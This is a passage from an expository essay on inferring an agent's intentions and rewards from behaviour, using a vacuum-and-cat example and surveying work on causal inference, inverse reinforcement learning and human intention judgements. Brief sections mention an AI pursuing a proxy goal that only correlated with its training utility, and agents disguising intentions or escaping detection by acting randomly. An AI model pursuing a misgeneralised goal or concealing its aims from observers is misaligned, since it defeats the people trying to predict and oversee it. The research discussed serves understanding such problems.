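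If β is also unknown, the learner can't determine even the sum c + k, because it equals 1 + 2/β. The sum is 5 at β = 0.5 and 2 at β = 2. At β = 1, the ridge runs through three of the four reward regions from the previous section. If β is above 2, the person's rewards could also lie in the small triangle where each outcome is needed.

The people who produce the same footage would behave very differently in the guarantee tests:

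| Person | Ordinary room | Floor clean in any case | Cat out in any case |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 3, k = 0, β = 1 | vacuums on 88% of days | 27% | 88% |
| c = 0, k = 3, β = 1 | vacuums on 88% of days | 88% | 27% |
| c = 3, k = −1, β = 2 | vacuums on 88% of days | 2% | 98% |

### The causal hierarchy theorem

We might hope that this is a fault of the Boltzmann formula and that a better account of how people choose would avoid it. But we can build the same problem without any formula for rational choice. Let S = 1 mean that a cleaning service is going to do the floor anyway, and let T = 1 mean that the neighbour has taken the cat, where the person knows about both. We can now replace the stopgap equation A = H in one of two ways:

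- A = H × (1 − S), for a person who vacuums to clean the floor
- A = H × (1 − T), for a person who vacuums to get the cat out

On every recorded day S = 0 and T = 0, so both equations reduce to A = H. If H = 1 on 88 percent of days, the two models produce the same footage. But if we set S = 1, the first person never vacuums and the second still vacuums on 88 percent of days.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. Roughly, their causal hierarchy theorem is that data from one of three layers (seeing, doing and imagining) almost never determine the answers to questions at a higher layer. Here "almost never" means that the exceptions have measure zero among all structural causal models, like a single point on a line. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does a larger sample of the same kind.

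The theorem leaves room for inferring the effects of interventions from observations combined with causal assumptions. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto for this is "no causes in, no causes out". In the living room, a learner may well know how vacuuming affects the floor and the cat. What it lacks is knowledge of whether A depends on S, on T or on both. But that is the very thing it wanted to find out, so supplying it as an assumption would mean assuming the answer. (Because the theorem is about models in general, it doesn't prove that any particular question about any particular person is undecidable. For the living room, the two equations above prove it.)

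Similarly, experiments don't always settle what would have happened on a particular day. Suppose an experimenter establishes that the person with c = 3 and k = 0 vacuums on 88 percent of ordinary days and on 27 percent of days when the floor is already clean. As with the two cats that each leave half the time, these percentages don't determine whether the person would have vacuumed last Tuesday if the floor had been clean anyway. But they do show that a guaranteed clean floor would have stopped the person on between 69 and 83 percent of the days on which they vacuumed. The footage alone is consistent with any share from 0 to 100 percent.

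### Finding an agent and finding its aim

*A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) gives a philosophical version of the same argument. Smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, and giving it up would remove both. These causal facts are the same whether a person smokes for the pleasure or for the damage. Although an effect depends on all of its causes, an action depends on only some of its effects, and the causal facts don't determine which ones.

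Compagno thinks we usually close this gap with general knowledge about why people do things. When we see someone turn on a stove under a pot, we know what stoves are for. Such knowledge would give the right answer about most people who own a vacuum cleaner, but the wrong one about the person who wants the cat out. A learner that used it would be relying on what it knew about other people.

In their later paper, Compagno and Zennaro ask what data can add. They define an intentional intervention as one in which an agent sets a variable X according to the value that one of X's effects, Y, would take if the agent did not intervene. They represent this with two copies of the causal model that share the same background factors. In the first copy, nobody intervenes. In the second, X is set to f(Y), where f is the agent's rule and Y comes from the first copy. They call the pair a structural final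 model and assume that researchers observe only the second copy. This avoids a loop, because the agent responds to Y in the first copy, while the agent's choice of X affects Y in the second.

Besides knowing the true causal structure, the agent has to act much faster than the background factors change, so that these factors are the same in both copies. Its rule f can be any deterministic rule, rational or not. Compagno and Zennaro consider this an advantage over Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach, because people often act irrationally.

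Compagno and Zennaro's first result concerns detecting an agent. Suppose that the weather and a heater both affect the temperature of a room, and neither affects the other. If nobody touches the heater, whether it is on should be independent of the weather. But if someone switches it on whenever the room would otherwise be cold, it will tend to be on in cold weather. Compagno and Zennaro prove that when two or more independent causes share an effect, and an agent controls one of them to influence that effect, the data can show a dependence that the causal graph rules out, which reveals the agent.

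They check this in a simulation. Weather and heater are fair coin flips (1 for good weather, 1 for a heater that is on), and the temperature is their sum plus a negligible amount of noise. In 10,000 samples without an agent, a standard statistical test finds no dependence between weather and heater. They then add an agent that turns the heater on if the temperature would otherwise be below 0.5 and off if not, and the dependence appears. (Taken literally, this rule also makes the agent switch off a heater that would have come on by itself in bad weather, so the room is cold on a quarter of days. The dependence is there all the same. The heater is on for half of the bad days and none of the good ones.)

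An agent can escape this kind of detection. If it sets the heater at random, no dependence appears, although the heater may be on more or less often than before. If it sets the heater exactly as the system would have set itself, it leaves no trace. Compagno and Zennaro therefore suggest that an unexpected dependence is enough to infer an agent, but that its absence doesn't rule one out. Inferring an agent from a dependence also requires a correct causal graph. Someone who found that the heater followed the weather could instead conclude that the graph was missing an arrow, perhaps because the heater has an outdoor sensor.

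The dependence also doesn't always reveal what the agent wants. Suppose laundry in the room dries in good weather or when the heater is on. A person who heats the room in bad weather might want to be warm or to have dry clothes, and the heater's use would depend on the weather in both cases. In the living room, the filter was clear and the cat could hear on every recorded day, so the demonstrations can't show the person's vacuuming depending on either.

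The second result does concern the agent's aim. It covers a simple fork, where one action has two separate effects and we already know that an agent controls the action. Compagno and Zennaro prove that we can identify the effect the agent acts for by intervening on each effect in turn and letting the agent respond. If fixing an effect at different values changes what the agent does, the agent was acting for that effect.

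Their simulation uses smoking again. Pleasure is 1 + 0.5 × smoking and tar is 0.3 × smoking, each with random noise added. The agent smokes if its pleasure would be above 1 without the agent intervening. By these equations, it smokes about 60 percent of the time. That rate doesn't change if the experimenter fixes tar at 0, but the agent stops smoking if the experimenter fixes pleasure at 0.

However, the same equations imply that if the experimenter fixed pleasure at 2, the agent would always smoke, even though it would have had the pleasure anyway. Someone who smokes for pleasure should stop in that case, since smoking no longer adds any. The heating agent makes the opposite mistake. It sensibly stops if the room will be warm anyway, but it leaves the heater on forever if the room will stay cold whatever it does. Both agents respond to the level of an outcome, whereas a person with a goal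 responds to how much the act changes the outcome. The proof only requires that the agent's behaviour differ between two fixed values, so it establishes which outcome the agent responds to. We would need to know more about f to tell whether the agent responds as someone who wanted that outcome would.

For the living room, this method means guaranteeing or blocking each outcome in turn. Compagno and Zennaro note that with more effects, an experimenter might have to test every combination of them. They leave finding intentions from observational data to future work. No method could find the person's intentions from our footage, because nothing in it varies independently of the person's choice.

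### What the demonstrator believes

Compagno and Zennaro make the convenient assumption that the agent knows the causal structure. Suppose someone vacuums because they wrongly believe that the noise drives away the mice in the walls. A learner with a correct model of how mice behave, which assumes that the person shares this model, will rule out the mice as a motive because vacuuming has no effect on them. It will then attribute the vacuuming to the floor or the cat, though the person may not care about either.

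Beliefs also matter when they are only slightly wrong. Suppose the person believes that vacuuming will clean the floor with probability q and drive the cat out with probability r. Vacuuming is then worth q × c + r × k − 1 to them. The footage still determines only β times this value, which now involves five unknowns instead of three. A person who values a clean floor at 3 and is sure that vacuuming will clean it vacuums as often as an otherwise identical person who values it at 6 but thinks a clogged filter will stop the vacuum from cleaning it half the time.

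Guarantee tests don't completely solve this problem. If the floor is going to be clean anyway, the person vacuums when r × k is greater than 1, so the result depends only on the product of a belief and a value. Someone with k = 3 who is certain the cat will leave gives the same results as someone with k = 6 who thinks there is an even chance. Suppose that carrying the cat out by hand always works but takes 3.5 units of effort. The person with k = 6 gets 2.5 from carrying the cat and only 2 from vacuuming, so they carry it. The person with k = 3 would lose 0.5 by carrying the cat, so they keep vacuuming. To predict these choices, a robot needs separate estimates of the belief and the value.

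Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, work out which choices would reveal a person's causal beliefs. They consider someone who can rank interventions, such as "run the machine" or "run the machine and put the cat out", and conditional plans of the form "if the filter is clear, do this, otherwise do that". The main idea is to look for extra interventions that the person considers pointless. Someone who is indifferent between running the machine and doing so while also putting the cat out presumably believes that the cat would have left anyway.

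Halpern and Piermont's main theorem gives five axioms that the ranking satisfies exactly when we can represent the person as maximizing expected utility with some causal model, some probabilities for the background factors and some utility function. Some of the axioms are about causation, such as that setting a variable to the value it already has must change nothing, and that the variables must not affect each other in a circle. Another requires the person to be certain of the model's equations, so they can be uncertain only about the background factors. We can therefore test whether someone's preferences fit any causal model at all. Schenone's *Causality* (2018) has a similar theorem, in which axioms on preferences are equivalent to the existence of a unique causal graph. Halpern and Piermont's theorem gives the equations as well as the arrows.

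But the equations aren't always unique. The person who only wants a clean floor and doesn't care about the cat is indifferent between running the machine and running it while putting the cat out, which suggests they believe the cat leaves. They are also indifferent between running the machine and running it while keeping the cat in, which suggests they believe it stays. Halpern and Piermont prove that the causal model is unique if and only if, for each variable, there is exactly one value that the person would consider pointless to add.

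If the person doesn't care whether the cat leaves, their choices can't show whether they foresaw that it would, which is necessary for its departure to count as a side effect. Even a slight preference is enough to reveal this. Someone with k = −0.5 would rather run the machine and keep the cat in than just run the machine, but only if they believe that the noise would otherwise drive it out.

This method also requires far richer evidence than a recording provides. The living room has four variables that the model explains (vacuuming, noise, floor and cat), and an intervention can leave each of them alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1. That makes 81 interventions, not counting conditional plans. The camera only shows the person choosing between vacuuming and not vacuuming.

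### Bounds on behaviour in a new environment

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the learner knows how the world works and has to find the reward. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the reverse case. They observe the utility an AI system receives but don't know the causal model that guides its decisions. They aim to predict what the system will do in an environment where nobody has seen it act.

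There are three main assumptions. First, the system maximizes expected utility according to its internal model, which describes its behaviour mathematically and is not a claim about what happens inside it. Second, the data include its utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Third, the system is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for what happens after each decision in the environment where the observer watched it. The observer must also have seen the results of every decision, so the system must have explored to some extent.

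Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Forty percent of patients have blood pressure at a certain level, Z = 1, and neither treatment changes a patient's blood pressure. Under treatment 1, 40 percent of all patients have Z = 1 and recover. Under treatment 0, 20 percent do. Which treatment would the AI choose for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at Z = 1?

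The second drug doesn't change the results for the 40 percent who would have had Z = 1 anyway. The observer has never seen what happens to the other 60 percent at Z = 1, and the AI's model could have anywhere from none to all of them recovering. In that model, therefore, treatment 1 cures between 40 and 100 percent of patients, and treatment 0 cures between 20 and 80 percent. The advantage of treatment 1 is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and at most 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With no data, the range would be −1 to 1, so the observer has learned something, but not enough to rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two explicit models that fit all the data. In one, treatment 1 cures 80 percent and treatment 0 cures 20 percent, while in the other the figures are 40 and 80 percent.

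Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision is left. Predictability depends mostly on how often the new condition already occurred by itself. Suppose 90 percent of patients already had Z = 1, and 70 percent of all patients had Z = 1 and recovered under treatment 1, compared with 40 percent under treatment 0. In the new environment, treatment 1 would cure at least 70 percent. Treatment 0 would cure at most 50 percent, which is the original 40 percent plus the 10 percent who did not already have Z = 1. The observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1.

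Data from several environments can narrow the bounds further, as can knowledge of the causal structure. But if the AI learns only that the causes of blood pressure have changed in some unknown way, its earlier decisions can never rule out any new decision. Knowing the result of the change helps somewhat. If 90 percent of patients in an older population have Z = 1, the advantage of treatment 1 for patients with Z = 1 is at least −0.55.

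Small violations of the assumptions weaken the observer's conclusions by a limited amount. If the AI's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55, and that of treatment 0 from −0.8 to −0.88. If the AI detects only large differences in utility, the observer can rule out a decision only when another is better by a large enough margin.

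Some questions about the AI's view of its own decisions are harder to answer from behaviour. On one definition, a decision is fair if the AI's model predicts the same utility for a person as it would if that person had belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the possible values of the difference between these two utilities always cover a range of width 1 that includes zero. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour that an AI intends to be unfair, or that it is even close to fair.

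The most important assumption here is that the observer sees the utility. An AI might have learned to pursue something that only correlated with the recorded utility in training, like the CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the bounds return to −1 and 1. If at least 90 percent of recorded recoveries also count as recoveries by the AI's own measure, the lowest possible advantages are −0.64 and −0.82. The observer can therefore narrow the bounds without knowing the AI's exact goal, but has to bring in information about how that goal relates to the recorded utility.

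Recording the person's utility wouldn't solve the problem in the living room either. Suppose a camera could measure the person's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was always 0.8 after vacuuming and 0.3 after doing nothing. The neighbour then takes the cat. The cat was always away when the person vacuumed, so we can still expect 0.8 from vacuuming. But the footage includes no day when the person did nothing and the cat was away, so satisfaction on such a day could be anything from 0 to 1. The advantage of vacuuming is therefore between −0.2 and 0.8, and either choice could be better. As with the flat ridge, we observe only the combined value of the clean floor and the absent cat.

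Some predictions don't require us to divide that value between the floor and the cat. The person whose log-odds of vacuuming are β(c + k − 1) = 2 would vacuum on more than 88 percent of days with a machine that took less effort. If both the clean floor and the cat's absence were guaranteed, the log-odds would be −β, so they would vacuum on fewer than half of all days. A learner that knew β = 1 could also partly predict the results of the separate tests. The log-odds are k − 1 when the floor is clean in any case and c − 1 when the cat is out in any case. Since c + k = 3, the two must add up to 1, so the person will vacuum on 62 percent of days or more in at least one of the tests, though the learner can't tell which.

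## Running the test inside a fitted model of the demonstrator

A passive learner can't hire a cleaning service for the person, but if it assumes a rule for how the person chooses, it can compute what would happen. For any guess at c and k, it can work out whether such a person would vacuum, whether they would stop if the floor were clean in any case, and which outcomes they intend. It can then average over the guesses that fit the footage. This requires no new data and takes four steps:

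1. The learner chooses a causal model of the room, a rule for how the person picks an action, and a prior, which is a probability distribution over c and k before seeing any footage.
2. It combines these with the recording using Bayes' rule. The output is a posterior, the distribution over c and k after seeing the footage.
3. For each pair of values for c and k, it applies a definition of intention in the causal model, such as the one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. The output is a yes or no for each outcome.
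4. It averages these answers, weighting each pair by its posterior probability. The output is the probability that the person intended the outcome.

We previously couldn't use Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition because the learner didn't know c and k. With a fitted model of the demonstrator, a distribution over them is enough. But the footage doesn't show how c + k divides between the floor and the cat, so that split has to come from the prior.

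### How the prior determines the answer

Suppose the person always picks the better option, and the footage shows them vacuuming. We can ignore days without vacuuming, since the person must have been unable to vacuum then, perhaps because they were away. One learner starts with the prior that c and k are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 3.

We can picture this learner drawing 9,000 pairs of values at random from a square with sides of length 3, about 1,000 pairs for each unit of area. In about 500 pairs, c + k is less than 1. A person with those values wouldn't vacuum, so the learner discards these pairs. Of the remaining 8,500, about 2,000 have c > 1 and k < 1, which makes the cat's departure a side effect. In the other 6,500, the person intends it, either alone or together with the clean floor. The probability that the person intended to drive the cat out is therefore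 6,500/8,500, or about 76 percent.

A second learner has the same prior for c but a uniform prior for k between −1 and 1, on the assumption that few people feel strongly about having a cat in the room. If it draws 6,000 pairs, about 4,000 of them fit the footage. Since k is never above 1, getting the cat out is never enough reason to vacuum by itself. The person therefore intends to get the cat out only if the clean floor isn't enough reason either, which requires c < 1. About 500 of the 4,000 pairs meet this condition, so the probability is 500/4,000, or 12.5 percent.

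| Prior | Pairs drawn | Pairs that fit the footage | Intends the cat's absence | Would vacuum even if the floor were clean in any case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c from 0 to 3, k from 0 to 3 | 9,000 | 8,500 | 6,500 (76%) | 6,000 (71%) |
| c from 0 to 3, k from −1 to 1 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 500 (12.5%) | 0 |

The last column shows that the two learners differ in their predictions of behavior, not only in how they apply the word "intended". Both observed data from the same person, but one predicts that the vacuuming will continue after a cleaning service takes over the floor, and the other predicts with certainty that it will stop.

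More recordings change neither figure. Everyone who remains possible after the first day of vacuuming would also vacuum on every later day, so later recordings rule nobody out. Even the first day only raised the first learner's probability that k was above 1 from 67 percent to 71 percent.

If the person sometimes makes mistakes, more footage helps only until the learner knows c + k. For the person who vacuums on 88 percent of days with β = 1, the sum is 3. The first learner's probability that the person intends the cat's absence then settles at two thirds, and the second learner's at zero. The likelihood is constant along the line c + k = 3, so each learner's prior determines where on that line the person probably is.

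Neither prior is obviously unreasonable, and other priors could give any figure from 0 to 100 percent. A result such as "76 percent" therefore mostly reflects what the learner assumed about people and cats, though it may look like a measurement of the person. The learner should at least repeat the calculation with several priors and report how much the answer changes.

### Inferring an intention from one choice

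Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, use this approach to model how people judge intentions in trolley problems. They first find the policy with the highest expected utility in an influence diagram of the agent's decision. Among the outcomes the agent can foresee under that policy, they then find the one with the highest product of utility and probability. The intention is the smallest part of this outcome whose removal from the diagram would change the best policy. The rest of the outcome is a side effect.

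Suppose an agent diverts a trolley from five people to one. Saving the five adds 5 to the agent's reward, the death of the one subtracts 1, and throwing the switch subtracts a tiny amount because leaving it alone is the default. If we remove the nodes for the one person, throwing the switch is still best, so the death is a side effect. If we remove the nodes for the five, the agent has no reason to throw the switch, so the agent intends to save them. In the living room, removing the floor makes the person stop if k is below 1, as in the guarantee test.

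The definition covers whole plans as well as single actions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues imagine a trolley heading for one person. A first switch sends it towards five people on a side track, and a second switch can then send it onto an empty track. The best plan is to throw both switches, so under the definition an agent who throws the first intends to throw the second and save everybody, even though the first action alone appears to put five people in danger.

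An observer usually doesn't know the agent's utilities, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the observer a prior over them. A computer draws a set of utilities at random from this prior, works out what an agent with those utilities would do, and keeps the draw only if that action matches the observed one. We used this procedure, called rejection sampling, on the 9,000 pairs.

The prior gives a 10 percent chance that the agent wants to kill as many people as possible. Otherwise, for each track, there is a separate 5 percent chance that the agent wants the people on it dead. The probability that the agent wants the people on the side track dead is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, or 14.5 percent. The prior also gives a 55 percent chance that the agent follows a norm of valuing loved ones more, in which case a brother counts as much as 30 strangers. It also includes some random variation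 in how much the agent values the people on each track.

We can see how the inference works by ignoring this random variation and considering only strangers. If the agent diverts the trolley from five people to one, only 5 percent of the draws that match the action come from agents who want the one person dead, and the rest come from agents who value all six lives. Nobody who values all lives equally would divert the trolley from one person to two, so every draw that matches that action comes from an agent who wants the two people dead. That single choice raises the probability of this desire from 14.5 to 100 percent, despite the charitable prior.

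A single choice can reveal a lot about intention if it would be a bad choice for people with the other likely motives. Diverting a trolley from one stranger to two is such a choice, because it makes sense only for someone with a sinister motive. Vacuuming the living room makes sense both for someone who wants a clean floor and for someone who wants the cat out, so even a thousand repetitions wouldn't reveal which motive the person has.

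Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared their model with the judgements of 100 participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant read about a man called Hank who throws a switch. The story had 11 versions, which differed in who stood on each track (one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother). Participants said whether Hank's action was morally permissible, whether he threw the switch in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also rated whether he believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should.

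In every version, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill, although throwing the switch did both. They were most likely to infer an intention to kill when he saved no more lives than he took, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. The model's predictions correlated with the participants' answers at 0.97, and using three parameters instead of five lowered the correlation only to 0.95.

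The fit is very good, but the participants were judging a fictional man, so there was no real intention for them to get right or wrong. The probabilities in the prior were also free parameters of the model. The study therefore gives good evidence that people judge intentions roughly as if following the four steps with a charitable prior, but it doesn't show how often the intentions they infer are correct.

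### The intention quotient

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) measures, without inferring a reward, how close an agent's behaviour comes to the best way of bringing about an event. The aim is to help investigators decide whether an autonomous car that hit somebody behaved as if it were trying to.

The method starts with a Markov decision process that models the situation, and the agent's policy in it. For each state, software computes three probabilities that the event will happen: the highest and lowest that any policy could achieve, and the probability under the agent's own policy. The scope of agency is the highest probability minus the lowest. The intention quotient is the agent's probability minus the lowest, divided by the scope of agency. For example, suppose the best policy for hitting a pedestrian would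 hit them with probability 0.9, the best policy for avoiding them would still hit them with probability 0.5, and the agent's policy would hit them with probability 0.8. The scope is then 0.4 and the quotient is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

To assess a sequence of states, called a trace, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, giving more weight to states with a larger scope. In their test case, they count an average quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided the average scope is at least 0.5. Otherwise, they generate counterfactual traces, which are variations of the original events, and include them in the average.

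In the test case, a simulation with about 120,000 states, a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk on a slippery road while a parked truck blocks the view. On the original trace, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18, meaning the car could do little to change whether it hit the pedestrian. The researchers then varied where the road was slippery and by how much, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. With 21 traces in total, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50, so they concluded there was evidence of intentional behaviour.

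They also tried two other driving policies in the same scenario. One ended with a quotient of 0.14 after 26 traces, which counts as evidence against an intention to hit the pedestrian. The other still had a quotient of about 0.53 at the researchers' limit of 100 traces, so they drew no conclusion about it. Cano Córdoba (2025) adds in a footnote in *Towards Responsible AI* that the first car was programmed to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The method therefore gave the right answer for that car, though the scenario was designed by hand to illustrate the method.

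The quotient works less well in the living-room example. On an ordinary day, the cat is certain to leave if the person vacuums and certain to stay if they do nothing. The scope of agency over the cat is 1, so the quotient is 1 for everyone who vacuums, including the person who would rather have the cat's company. The quotient is also 1 for the clean floor. This happens because the quotient measures how effectively an action promotes an outcome, and an action can promote a side effect as effectively as an intended outcome.

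Counterfactual traces can help if they contain the right variation. Suppose we add a day on which the person can see that the filter is clogged. Someone with c = 3 and k = 0 would do nothing on that day, which gives a quotient of 0 for the cat and an average of 0.5 over the two days. Someone with c = 0 and k = 3 would vacuum on both days and keep an average of 1. However, a day when the cat is deaf or the neighbour has taken it would get no weight, because the person can't affect whether the cat leaves and the scope is therefore 0. The method thus ignores how an agent behaves when the outcome is blocked or guaranteed, which is the evidence that the other tests of intention use.

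Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they need a correct model of everything relevant in the environment, as well as the agent's policy. They also point out that a policy doesn't reveal the agent's beliefs, which is one reason they claim to find only incomplete evidence of intention. Cano Córdoba adds that an agent acting at random could produce the same behaviour. Conversely, an agent that intends the event might fall short of the best policy because its training ended early, because it has several goals, or because it learned in a slightly different environment.

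Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest that inverse reinforcement learning might provide a policy for an agent whose policy isn't available, but they warn that it must be accurate before anyone uses it to hold the agent accountable. In the living room, the missing part of the policy is what the person would do with a clogged filter. Vacuuming is then worth k − 1, so the person vacuums only if k is above 1. The learner that allowed k to be as high as 3 would put the chance of vacuuming at 71 percent, and the learner that capped k at 1 would put it at zero. Fitting a policy to the footage therefore makes the result depend on the prior again.

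### Separating rationality from reward

Every inference about the person so far has assumed that they are trying to get what they value, perhaps with random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the policy and has to work out which planner and reward produced it.

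Any reward is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. This can be proved by defining, for any policy, a planner that produces it whatever the reward is. For example, someone who vacuums purely out of routine might value a clean floor, a dusty floor or nothing at all. A robot that knows nothing about the planner therefore has no safe policy, because for every policy there is some possible reward under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

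Observing the person in more environments doesn't solve this problem, because someone with the opposite values can make the same choice in every possible room. Take the person with c = 3 and k = 0, and imagine a second person whose values are all reversed, so that a clean floor is worth −3 and the effort of vacuuming is worth +1. This second person also has a perverse planner that always picks the worse option. In the ordinary room, vacuuming is worth −2 to them and doing nothing is worth 0, so they vacuum. If the floor will be clean in any case, vacuuming is worth −2 and doing nothing is worth −3, so they do nothing.

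The behavioural test of intention therefore gives the same result for both, which is that they intend the clean floor. This is correct in the sense that the floor makes a difference to both people's choices. But one of them likes clean floors and the other hates them, so a robot that had to please them would need to know more than the test result. (Setting the value of effort at −1 excludes the mirror-image person, but only because we have assumed that people dislike effort.)

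Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help the learner rule out the perverse planner. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. In any reasonable programming language, swapping a planner and reward for their mirror images takes only a few extra instructions, so the two explanations are about equally complex.

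Some explanations that seem absurd are even among the simplest. In one, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This explanation is at most slightly longer than the shortest description of any planner and reward that fit the behaviour. Given that description, a short program can run the planner to get the policy, and another can turn the policy into the new reward. In the living room, the person would be vacuuming for the sake of vacuuming, and by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition would intend neither the clean floor nor the absent cat.

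By contrast, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an explanation people would find sensible is quite complex, because it has to specify human biases in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of a shopper's choices has to separate preferences from this bias. People's ideas of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and a person's idea can change when they hear an argument.

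This part of the argument is less secure than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. They also note that someone could design a programming language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but choosing a language for that purpose would be another way of assuming the answer. The result about mirror images is probably a serious enough problem by itself, because it means a preference for simplicity doesn't help a robot determine whether a person likes clean floors or hates them.

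### How people infer intentions

People nevertheless judge each other's intentions all the time. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) point out that when an act has both good and bad effects, moral judgements of it can change dramatically depending on which effect the agent intended. In their example, you raise your hand and hit someone who has suddenly stood up. People may blame you more if you meant to hit her than if you only wanted to answer a question.

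People also often agree about what someone prefers and when that person is being irrational, which seems to conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They reply that the result applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. In the living room, we might assume that people dislike effort, that they rarely want the opposite of what they work for, and that people who vacuum usually care about the floor. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data.

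More recent experiments show how well one such assumption can work. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg showed participants a red figure trying to reach a star in limited time, and a blue figure that could help or hinder it by moving boxes. Their model starts by giving each of blue's possible goals equal probability. After each move, it updates the probabilities according to how sensible that move would be for each goal. In the first experiment, the model's inferences correlated at 0.93 with participants' judgements of blue's intention.

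An even prior was enough here because blue's moves were informative. Someone trying to hinder red is unlikely to pull a box out of its way, just as someone trying to save lives is unlikely to divert a trolley towards more people. But this inference depends on the assumption that blue is reasonably competent, since a clumsy enough saboteur might also clear the path. The task is also easier than the one in the living room, because participants only had to decide whether blue was helping or hindering, not which of two simultaneous effects it intended.

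Wu and colleagues also modelled a blue figure that knows red is trying to infer its intentions, and that may want to look helpful while hindering. A demonstrator could also disguise an intention. A person who is embarrassed about chasing the cat out, and who knows about the camera, might vacuum only when the floor is dusty enough to give them an excuse. A fitted model that left out the wish to make a good impression would attribute too much of the vacuuming to wanting a clean floor.

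People's use of the word "intentionally" doesn't always match the formal definitions either. According to Quillien's *Luck and intentional action*, people call an outcome intentional if the agent's desire for it was a strong and reliable cause of it. Most people won't say a novice marksman hit the target intentionally if his shot went wild and landed there by luck, even though he wanted to hit it as much as an expert would. Quillien found that when people deny that a lucky outcome was intentional, they also deny that it happened because the agent wanted it.

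People's judgments of intention also depend on the available alternatives. Quillien discusses earlier experiments with machines that dispense pink and grey gumballs at random. People were more willing to say that someone got a pink gumball intentionally if she had chosen the mostly pink machine over a mostly grey one than if the mostly pink machine was the only one. This fits the earlier result that a person with k = 0.5 intends the cat's absence only if they could have used a quiet vacuum cleaner instead.

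In another case, people disagree with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Only box eight contains poison, and it happens to open. People tend to say that Joan killed Bill intentionally but did not open box eight intentionally. Under the definition, she intended both, because she would have had no reason to pull the lever if the same box were going to open without her, and box eight was the one she would have liked to open.

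A learner that copied how people use the word "intentionally" would therefore pick up their views on luck as well as their assumptions about motives. Suppose the cat flees the noise on only one day in ten, and someone with c = 0 and k = 20 vacuums for that chance. Vacuuming is worth 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 to this person. If Quillien is right, people might hesitate to say that this person drove the cat out intentionally on the day it worked. But a household robot that could reliably carry the cat out would need to know that k is 20.

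## Ordinary variation in the data that can replace an intervention

In the living room footage, the clean floor and the absent cat always occur together. In a real house, one would sometimes occur without the other, because somebody mopped the night before, the cat spent the morning in the garden, or the filter clogged halfway through. If the camera happens to record enough days like these, a passive learner can get the results of an intention test without anyone intervening.

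### Days that start with an outcome in place

If the floor is already clean one morning and the cat is on the sofa, the person faces the same choice as when a cleaning service guarantees a clean floor. Similarly, a morning when the floor is dusty and the cat is in the garden can replace the intervention in which the neighbour takes the cat, provided the cat will stay out.

A learner can learn more from one such morning than from years of ordinary ones. The two people from before vacuum equally often on ordinary days at β = 1, one only for the clean floor (c = 3, k = 0) and the other only to get the cat out (c = 0, k = 3). When the floor starts clean, the first person does nothing 73 percent of the time and the second 12 percent. If the learner starts with even odds and sees three mornings when the floor starts clean and the person doesn't vacuum, the odds that the person only wants a clean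 floor rise to about 230 to 1.

Such mornings may be rare. If 2 percent of days start with a clean floor, the chance that n days include none of them is 0.98^n, so the camera has to run for 149 days, or about five months, to have a 95 percent chance of recording at least one. Recording at least three with the same probability takes 313 days. Mornings with both outcomes in place are rarer still. If each outcome is in place on 2 percent of mornings, independently of the other, the camera has to run for more than 20 years to have a 95 percent chance of recording both on the same morning.

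### When the person stops

So far, the person has made a single choice about vacuuming each day. Suppose instead that vacuuming the floor takes 20 minutes, that each minute cleans a twentieth of it and subtracts 0.05 from the person's reward for effort, and that the cat bolts after two minutes. After that, the person can gain only from cleaning the rest of the floor, so each further minute is worth (c − 1)/20. The person with c = 3 continues until the floor is clean, and the person with c = 0 switches off as soon as the cat has gone. This gives the same inequality on c as the neighbour's help, and it does so every day the person vacuums. The learner needs only outcomes that arrive at different times and a camera that records when things happen.

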